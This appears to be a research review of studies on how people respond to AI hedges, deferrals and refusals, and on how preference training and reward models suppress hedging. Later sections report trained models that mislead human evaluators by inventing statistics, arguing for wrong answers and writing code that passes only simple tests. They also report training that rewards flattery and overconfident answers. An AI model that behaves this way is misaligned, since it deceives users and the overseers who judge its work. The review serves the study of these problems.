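| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | +4 |

People who saw the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. With ideal hedges, people decided about as well as those who could see the board. They accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried an ideal hedge, compared with 59% when people saw the description alone.

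The model's own hedges made the AI sound just as unsure but helped much less. On the wrong moves they marked, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the right moves they marked, it fell from 87% to 49%. On wrong moves without a hedge, it rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The last two comparisons are only descriptive, but they suggest that poorly placed hedges put readers off good answers and may make unhedged errors look safer.

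The difference between the versions with ideal hedges and the model's own hedges was statistically significant, but the effect of the model's hedges on the errors they marked was not. People who saw ideal hedges were much better at accepting right moves and rejecting wrong ones.

This was a hard test of real hedging, because the model's confidence distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves. Models' confidence is usually a better guide to correctness on factual questions, so their hedges there should be more useful than the ones Poelitz and colleagues tested, but less useful than ideal ones.

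Readers accepted a third of the errors that even the ideal hedges marked. Some may have accepted a move they doubted because a misplaced puzzle piece does no harm. Their choices also had no effect on the recorded game, so the experiment cannot show how many people would ignore a hedge on a drug dose.

### How often people check

In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. They most often looked for more information online, read the AI's sources or looked at what others had written on the topic. The least common methods were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing chatbots. Yet 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday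 questions.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot replies from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed what the chatbot had said in 29% of those cases, and carried on without visible objection in the rest. Some may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the records would not show.

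Users were more likely to question and to dispute replies that expressed uncertainty, and the link was slightly stronger for questioning. The hedges may not have caused the questions, because chatbots may hedge more on topics that people already doubt. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure provides no independent evidence. About 32% of the replies that users could have checked invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

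### What carries over to claims that readers cannot check

The experiments differed in where the hedges appeared, whether readers could look for evidence and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Which answers carried hedges or confidence cues | Could readers check? | What readers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Half, chosen at random | Yes, with links and web search | Answered the question |
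| Steyvers and colleagues | Researchers varied the wording | They judged from the explanation | Estimated the chance that the answer was right |
| Rathi and colleagues | Researchers varied the wording | They could choose to look it up | Relied on the reply or looked it up |
| Warren and colleagues | High or low, regardless of correctness | They saw only a screenshot | Rated accuracy and trust |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | The model's own uncertainty | Yes, with links and web search | Answered the question |
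| Poelitz and colleagues | Known errors, or the model's own uncertainty | Only against their instruction, unless they saw the board | Chose what to do next |

When readers can check an answer, a hedge can help even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is right, because it may prompt them to look for evidence. The study by Kim and colleagues shows this benefit, but the one by Villavicencio and colleagues shows that a detailed display of uncertainty can instead replace outside checking.

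When readers cannot check answers, hedges have to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The most relevant evidence comes from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which participants judged answers from the explanations, and from the puzzle players who could not see the board. Both groups made better judgments when the hedges reflected real differences in reliability. The puzzle players gained no clear benefit from hedges based on a confidence signal that was no better than chance.

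The wording of a hedge still matters when a claim cannot be checked. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge had a clearer effect than an impersonal one, but those readers could look up the answers. Stronger wording cannot correct a poorly placed hedge, and it may do more harm by leading readers to doubt more of the correct answers.

Feedback also affects how well these results apply to uncheckable claims. When Warren and colleagues revealed the correct answer after a single exchange, trust changed far more than it had with any indicator. Readers of such claims get no feedback, so they have to rely on hedges they cannot check.

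## How readers respond when the model declines to answer

Readers often accept wrong answers despite a hedge, but withholding those answers helps only if readers do better without them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared hedging with withholding, using an image classifier rather than a language model. The researchers asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal, which is hard to tell when the animal is distant or camouflaged. The classifier was unsure about all 80 photographs and would have passed them to a person. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

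| Message | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, but here is its prediction | about 59% |

People did about three percentage points better with the second message, a plain deferral, than with the fourth, which is close to a hedged answer. The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Across all four messages, people were significantly less accurate when shown the model's prediction and significantly more accurate when told that the model had deferred.

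The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so a reader who knew this would have ignored them. But without a deferral notice, wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, while right ones raised it by only 5.1. If people reacted the same way to a better model, its predictions would have to be right more than about 63% of the time to help. Wrong predictions did more damage because people and the model struggled with the same photographs. People were usually right already on the photographs the model got right, but they were close to guessing and easier to sway on the ones it got wrong.

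Bondi and colleagues suspect the deferral notice helped because it warned people that a photograph was difficult, so they looked more carefully. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose has no comparable evidence to examine. The researchers also doubt that the same message would be best for other tasks or for experts.

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) also found that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy more than correct ones improved it. They asked people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, and analysed 108 responses. Ten of the 30 phrases were ambiguous, such as one saying only that quality mattered more than brand. On those phrases, participants were right 76% of the time if the software suggested the correct label, 69% if it abstained and 42% if it suggested the wrong one. The 7-point gain from correct suggestions could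 have been due to chance, unlike the 27-point loss from wrong ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that suggestions would have to be right about 79% of the time to be better than abstaining. Of the people who saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced them.

That threshold is high partly because people could work out most of the labels themselves. Readers who would otherwise guess blindly gain more from a right answer and lose less from a wrong one.

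*Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared two approaches, one that showed the AI's confidence and one that hid its suggestion whenever the person was more likely than the AI to be right. Hiding suggestions lowered accuracy when the hidden suggestion was correct. When the AI was confident but wrong, people who saw its confidence did slightly worse than people in the group with hidden suggestions, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

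### How a deferral changes the reader's own judgment

Simulations of abstention usually assume that people who get no answer decide as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians treating written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The AI could therefore give a prediction for one condition and withhold one for another.

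Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the second group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the conditions whose predictions were withheld from the second group.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
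| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a needed treatment may be more harmful here than giving an unneeded one.

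Familiarity with such tools may reduce the problem. Clinicians who had never used one in their practice missed treatments at a rate 13 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group contained more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may have added to the errors in the later ones.

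A chatbot could cause the same kind of error by answering only part of a question. If it discusses two possible causes of a symptom and says it cannot assess a third, the reader may conclude that the third is unlikely. To avoid this, the chatbot would have to say clearly that the third cause is still possible.

Deferring to a person improves accuracy only if that person can do better than the model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), the questions on which the AI had low confidence were also harder for people, and people were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. So handing them the difficult questions would not have produced more right answers.

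Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, propose a rule for deciding when a system should give advice. For each kind of case, they compare how often people err with and without the advice. If people err on 40% of cases without it and 30% with it, showing it reduces the error rate by 10 percentage points. If they instead err on 50% with it, the system should withhold it. When the system can give advice in only a limited number of cases, it should choose those where advice reduces errors most.

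Under this rule, whether the model should answer depends on more than its confidence. An answer that is 60% likely to be right might help a novice but mislead an expert who would have been right without it. In two user studies, people did at least as well when the system chose when to show advice as when they chose for themselves, though they may have been less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. To apply the rule, a developer has to observe people's decisions with and without advice on cases with known answers, and uncheckable claims have no known answers.

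### Satisfaction with refusals

Users may dislike it when a model declines to answer, even when this protects them from errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 American adults rated an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies in advance, and each reply was true, deliberately false or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups, one saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer. The other also saw a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

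| Refusals among 18 replies | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. They rated true answers as more accurate than false ones, at about 3.9 compared with about 3.1. But 3.1 is around the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the false answers might be right. The experiment therefore does not show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

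Explanations raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. Four refusals in 18 replies is 22%, far below the share of questions that the more cautious models declined on SimpleQA Verified. Explanations may therefore do little to make such models more satisfying to use. The reasons in the experiment were also made up, and a real model that gave a false reason for abstaining would add another claim the reader could not check.

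Refusals had less effect on opinions of the system as a whole. Participants rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and their intention to use it again. The average of these ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. Papenmeier and colleagues likewise found that people considered software that abstained on ambiguous phrases to be as competent and trustworthy as software that always suggested a label.

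People with a strong need for definite answers were an exception. Nahar and colleagues measured this need with statements about, for example, disliking uncertain situations. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Those with a stronger need also saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers. A developer who made a chatbot answer more often to please these users would expose them to errors they are less likely to spot.

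Refusing some questions did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate to participants. They had no reason to think those answers were more accurate, because half were false in every group, however often the system refused. Nahar and colleagues did not test whether people would notice if refusals did make a model's remaining answers more reliable.

### Satisfaction or accurate decisions

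Right-or-wrong grading gives a false answer and an abstention the same score, but participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated false answers at least a point higher than refusals, so even an answer certain to be wrong would have raised average satisfaction. If developers used these ratings to decide when a model should answer, the model would never abstain. Developers who train models on people's preferences also face this problem.

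The accuracy of people's decisions is a better measure of success, and it can favour the opposite policy. In the laptop and jacket task, people labelled ambiguous phrases far better when the software abstained than when it gave a wrong suggestion. But overall accuracy can hide harm, so researchers have to count errors separately when some are worse than others. Jabbour and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI, yet clinicians missed significantly more needed treatments when the AI deferred.

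Satisfaction still matters, because a frustrated user may switch to a chatbot that guesses more. The stable overall ratings suggest that occasional refusals don't necessarily make people leave, but ratings given after 15 minutes cannot show who would still be using the system a month later.

Satisfaction is also much easier to measure than accuracy when claims cannot be checked, because readers can say whether they liked an answer even when nobody can tell whether it led to the right decision. Developers are therefore most likely to rely on satisfaction for these claims, where they are also least able to discover that it is misleading them.

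### Whether withholding advice makes people more receptive

People may be more willing to accept advice from an adviser who gives it less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

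In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. In fact, they withheld its advice at random on two of the first six decisions and displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they had not chosen. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

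Among the 455 people analysed, the effect of withholding advice depended on how expert they considered themselves. The 30% or so who rated their financial skills highest accepted the later advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld some advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time if the AI had withheld advice and 73.4% if it had not, a fall that could have been due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses to withheld advice was statistically significant. How well people actually chose before seeing advice did not predict their response.

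Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept self-perceived experts from losing interest in it. When their initial choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it in 57% of cases early on and 41% later. Among those who sometimes received none, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported spending less mental effort on the advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). Wolczynski and colleagues think this probably explains the higher acceptance, but in their analysis it accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

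Accepting more of the advice helped people in this experiment because the advice was sound. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same receptiveness could lead people to accept more errors. An exploratory analysis suggested that withholding advice also improved the final choices of self-perceived experts relative to other people's.

The AI's silences were random, but participants could not tell that they were not timed as the instructions described. This is especially relevant to claims that readers cannot check, because a model that abstains arbitrarily could make confident readers as receptive as one that abstains when it is likely to be wrong. However, silence did not increase self-perceived experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, which fits the finding by Nahar and colleagues that refusals do not make other answers seem more accurate.

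### When an answer is always available

A model that always answers can also affect whether its users admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. Nearly all of these answers were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions the model could not answer.

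In experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, participants with access to AI decided whether to ask for its answer. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
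| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. People with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so access also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. In experiment 2, which measured confidence, access raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

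Putting money at stake made people ask for the AI's answer less often and get more questions right, but it did not restore their caution. With these stakes in experiment 3, people without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Both groups could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

These results strengthen the case for abstaining when a model would almost certainly be wrong, but they do not show how people respond when it abstains. The comparison groups had no AI, and clinicians who saw a deferral behaved differently from those without AI, so the two conditions are not interchangeable. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested neither a model that is usually right nor wrong answers that were hedged. A clear hedge might keep people willing to say "I don't know" while still giving them an answer to consider.

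### What people do after a refusal

The value of a refusal depends on what the reader does next. For the cautious reader from the earlier example, who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 from a wrong one, withholding an answer that is 60% likely to be right avoids an expected loss of 0.6 if the reader then does nothing. If the reader instead acts on a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, worse than acting on the withheld answer. If the reader instead consults a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the expected value after subtracting 0.1 for the consultation is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = +0.7.

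The experiments provide little evidence about which of these outcomes is most common. Bondi et al., Papenmeier et al., and Jabbour et al. required a decision on every case, so their participants had to rely on their own judgment or guess. Participants in Nahar et al. only rated the replies and could not rephrase a question. Those in Wolczynski et al. could keep or change the choice they had already made. Marcoccia et al. let people decline but did not record whether they looked anything up or asked another chatbot.

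The best evidence on searching is the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people without AI could use the internet and did at least as well as people who saw hedged answers. But the people without AI had not first been refused an answer by a chatbot. Someone whom one chatbot has just refused may be more likely to try another than to look for a reliable source, and if the second chatbot gives them a guess, the refusal won't have helped them.

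The wording of a refusal might influence what readers do next. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found brief refusals more frustrating than replies that gave more information or redirected them. People who were less frustrated did not necessarily follow the suggestion. A developer who wants a chatbot to send doctors to a pharmacist would need to measure how many go, how long it takes and whether they get the right dose.

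## How training on human preferences affects hedging and abstaining

Developers train models on reactions much like those of the readers in these experiments. In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from raters' choices between two replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula. The reward model gives each reply a score R, and training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of

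−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means that the rater is equally likely to pick either reply, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of picking the one with the higher score. If raters chose a plain answer over a hedged version of it 55% of the time, the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.2.

Even a gap that small can change a model's behaviour a lot, because reinforcement learning consistently pushes towards the higher score. Developers usually limit this change by subtracting a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by e^(gap/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model originally hedged half its answers. A gap of 0.2 would then multiply the odds by about 7.4, and the model would hedge only 12% of the time, even though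 the raters were almost evenly split.

### What happened to calibration

The best-known evidence that this kind of training harms calibration comes from an older model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after RLHF. The model had not lost knowledge, since its average score on the multiple-choice parts of various exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites GPT-4 as evidence that post-training can damage calibration while accuracy improves.

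RLHF may not be the only cause. Developers usually first train the model on examples of requests and good replies, a step called instruction tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that this step significantly damaged calibration and that RLHF afterwards added little further damage. But Leng and colleagues found that RLHF made both calibration and discrimination worse than they were after instruction tuning, though accuracy generally rose. The findings may differ because Leng and colleagues measured confidence by asking models to state it on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores were spread out before RLHF and mostly near the top afterwards.

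Some of the damage to a model's internal probabilities is easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but that setting its "temperature" to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the model's options closer together without changing their order. At 2.5, a 99% probability in a choice between two answers becomes about 86%. The model had evidently kept much of its information about which answers were doubtful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also improved the calibration of preference-trained models, both with temperature and with further fine-tuning. But neither repair adds words like "probably" to the reply, and most readers see only the words.

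### How raters and reward models treat hedges

To find out why models hedge so little, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

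The choices used to train the reward model were much less lopsided. In its four training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

By the formula above, a preference of that size corresponds to a score gap of at most about 0.2, but the gap between plain and hedged openings was 5.89. The comparison is rough, because reward models normally score whole replies and these fragments did not name a city. Still, it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference against hedging into a large penalty.

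In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, readers relied on plain and emphatic replies equally often, nearly 90% of the time, which suggests that people already take plain statements as confident and that emphasis adds little. Yet when the researchers prompted models to express their certainty, RLHF versions used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while earlier versions used more hedges. The reward scores may explain this, because the prompt discourages plain answers and emphatic answers score better than hedged ones.

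The counts from the datasets do not prove that raters disliked hedging itself. A model that hedges when it is unsure will tend to hedge in its worse answers, which raters may have rejected for being wrong. Leng and colleagues removed this problem by attaching high or low confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even for replies that raters had originally rejected.

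The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (March 2026) tested five models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader of a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

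Fein and colleagues think a reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward for a right answer by a and raises the reward for a wrong one by b. A model whose chance of being right is p then gains from hedging only when p is below b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, it should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. But if a hedge lowers the reward for wrong answers too, as it usually did in these tests, hedging lowers the model's expected reward however unsure it is.

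To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues recorded each reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They averaged the differences and removed that component before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models favoured plain answers on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers otherwise. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

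This is promising for uncheckable claims, because writing hedged and plain versions of an answer doesn't require knowing whether it is true. A related correction for stated confidence was less reliable. It raised the correlation between one reward model's preferred confidence level and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the strength. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so we don't know whether it would hedge more sensibly.

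### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which could remove the bias or make it worse. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models, all now old, as judges. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. The researchers then added a hedge to the reply without changing its answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct GPT-4 replies.

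| Judge | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

As a judge, GPT-4o rejected many correct answers just because they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception among the judges. Some of the judges' strictness is defensible, because the added hedges included phrases like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably count as declining to answer.

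Hedges can also reverse a comparison between models. Without hedges, Llama 3 70B, as the judge, preferred GPT-4o's replies to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's replies, this fell to 22.8%. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two versions of a model could discard the better one because it hedged more.

### Whether raters penalize abstention more

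A model trained on human preferences could avoid the penalty for hedging by abstaining, but only if raters penalize abstaining less than hedging. The closest data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues used a language model to label the traits of replies in 10,000 of these conversations from mid-2024, then measured how well each trait predicted the votes. Confident statements scored +0.10, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, the same as refusing to answer.

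Voters may dislike hedging and refusing to different degrees despite the equal scores, because each score multiplies how strongly votes agree with a trait by how often one reply shows it more than the other. If replies differed in hedging in half of all pairs and voters chose the more hedged reply in 45% of those pairs, the score would be −0.05. The score would be the same if only one reply refused in 5% of pairs and the refusal lost every time. Refusals are probably much rarer than differences in hedging, so a refusal probably loses more votes than extra hedging does.

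Many of these refusals may have had nothing to do with missing knowledge. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content from the other model. An earlier version of that work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that a dislike of uncertainty was one of the preferences that predicted raters' choices in six widely used datasets.

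Readers also seem to dislike abstention more than hedging. The first-person hedges tested by Kim and colleagues lowered people's willingness to use the system by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, while Nahar and colleagues found that readers were at least a point less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. But the two experiments asked different people different questions, and no study here gave raters plain, hedged and withheld versions of the same uncertain answer, so the question remains open. If readers do dislike abstention more, preference training should push a model that doesn't know the answer from "I don't know" towards a hedged guess, and from there towards a plain one.

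### When raters cannot check

Raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones can at least penalize confident errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues studied what happens when raters struggle to tell them apart. One task was the passage task described earlier, in which a model picks one of two answers and argues for it. The researchers ran it with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. People in a pilot study mostly tried a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

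RLHF raised approval in all three settings but hardly changed how often the models were right. The table shows how evaluators' judgments changed. Its last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
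| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the second reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct judgment, so carelessness does not explain the result. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

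A later attempt to replicate the result casts doubt on its cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

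Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that could read whole passages, showed the passages to the reward model too, and had the language model reason before answering. RLHF on general preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design, but their paper had not mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they retrained models only for the passage task with the general reward model. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task.

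The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both the language model and the reward model the information they need. It may be better evidence about claims that cannot be checked. When a doctor asks for a dose that nobody has studied, neither model has that information, much as in the faulty setup, so training can reward only how the answer sounds.

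Even so, the harm does not always occur. When Chandna and colleagues put the shortened passages back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Neither study shows how such training affects hedging or abstention, because the models always had to pick an answer and defend it.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

Raters are sometimes right to mark hedges down, for example when every answer carries the same disclaimer or when the model hedges a fact it reliably gets right. Chatbot Arena voters generally favoured longer replies, so they were not marking hedges down simply for adding length. Their apparent preference for confident replies may partly be a preference for accurate ones, because Findeis and colleagues found that replies labelled more confident also tended to be labelled more accurate. The labels are noisy, though, since two people judging which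 reply in a pair was more confident agreed only 67% of the time.

The task developers give raters also affects how they treat hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, people with a reference answer judged plain replies correctly 87.3% of the time and hedged replies 87.0%. The test was small, with 100 questions and nine people, but it suggests that raters don't penalise hedging when asked to decide whether an answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend training raters to recognise their bias against uncertainty. Uncheckable claims have no reference answer, so developers would have to give raters something else, such as how often the model contradicts itself when asked again.

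Paid raters with instructions differ from ordinary users, who vote for whatever they like. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they argue that the experiments by Wen and colleagues provide little evidence about whether, or how much, this happens with feedback from paid raters. The research company Prolific has collected more than 100,000 comparisons of chatbots. According to its *The State of HUMAINE*, the combined votes would teach a model to flatter, even though people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1.

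Developers now filter preference data, adjust reward models for known biases and, where an answer key exists, reward correct answers directly. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions on SimpleQA, so modern training doesn't force a model to guess. But answer keys help only with claims that someone can check. Developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", as a lecture from the RLHF Book puts it. Raters' tastes therefore probably have the most influence on claims that nobody can check, where a missing hedge is hardest to notice.

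## What happens when training rewards abstention or stated confidence

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the model for being right instead of relying on raters' preferences. But if they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, training favours guessing over abstaining, as right-or-wrong tests do. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to penalize errors, so that a model scores better by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. The other is to have the model answer every question with a stated probability, and to score both the answer and the probability.

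### Penalizing errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version of the penalty Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, which sets a confidence threshold of λ/(1 + λ). They trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty, on 80,000 logic puzzles. In these puzzles, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which.

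Without a penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 brought errors below 2%. Models trained with these penalties abstained on about 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they were not abstaining at random.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems. The figures marked "about" follow from the others.

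| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

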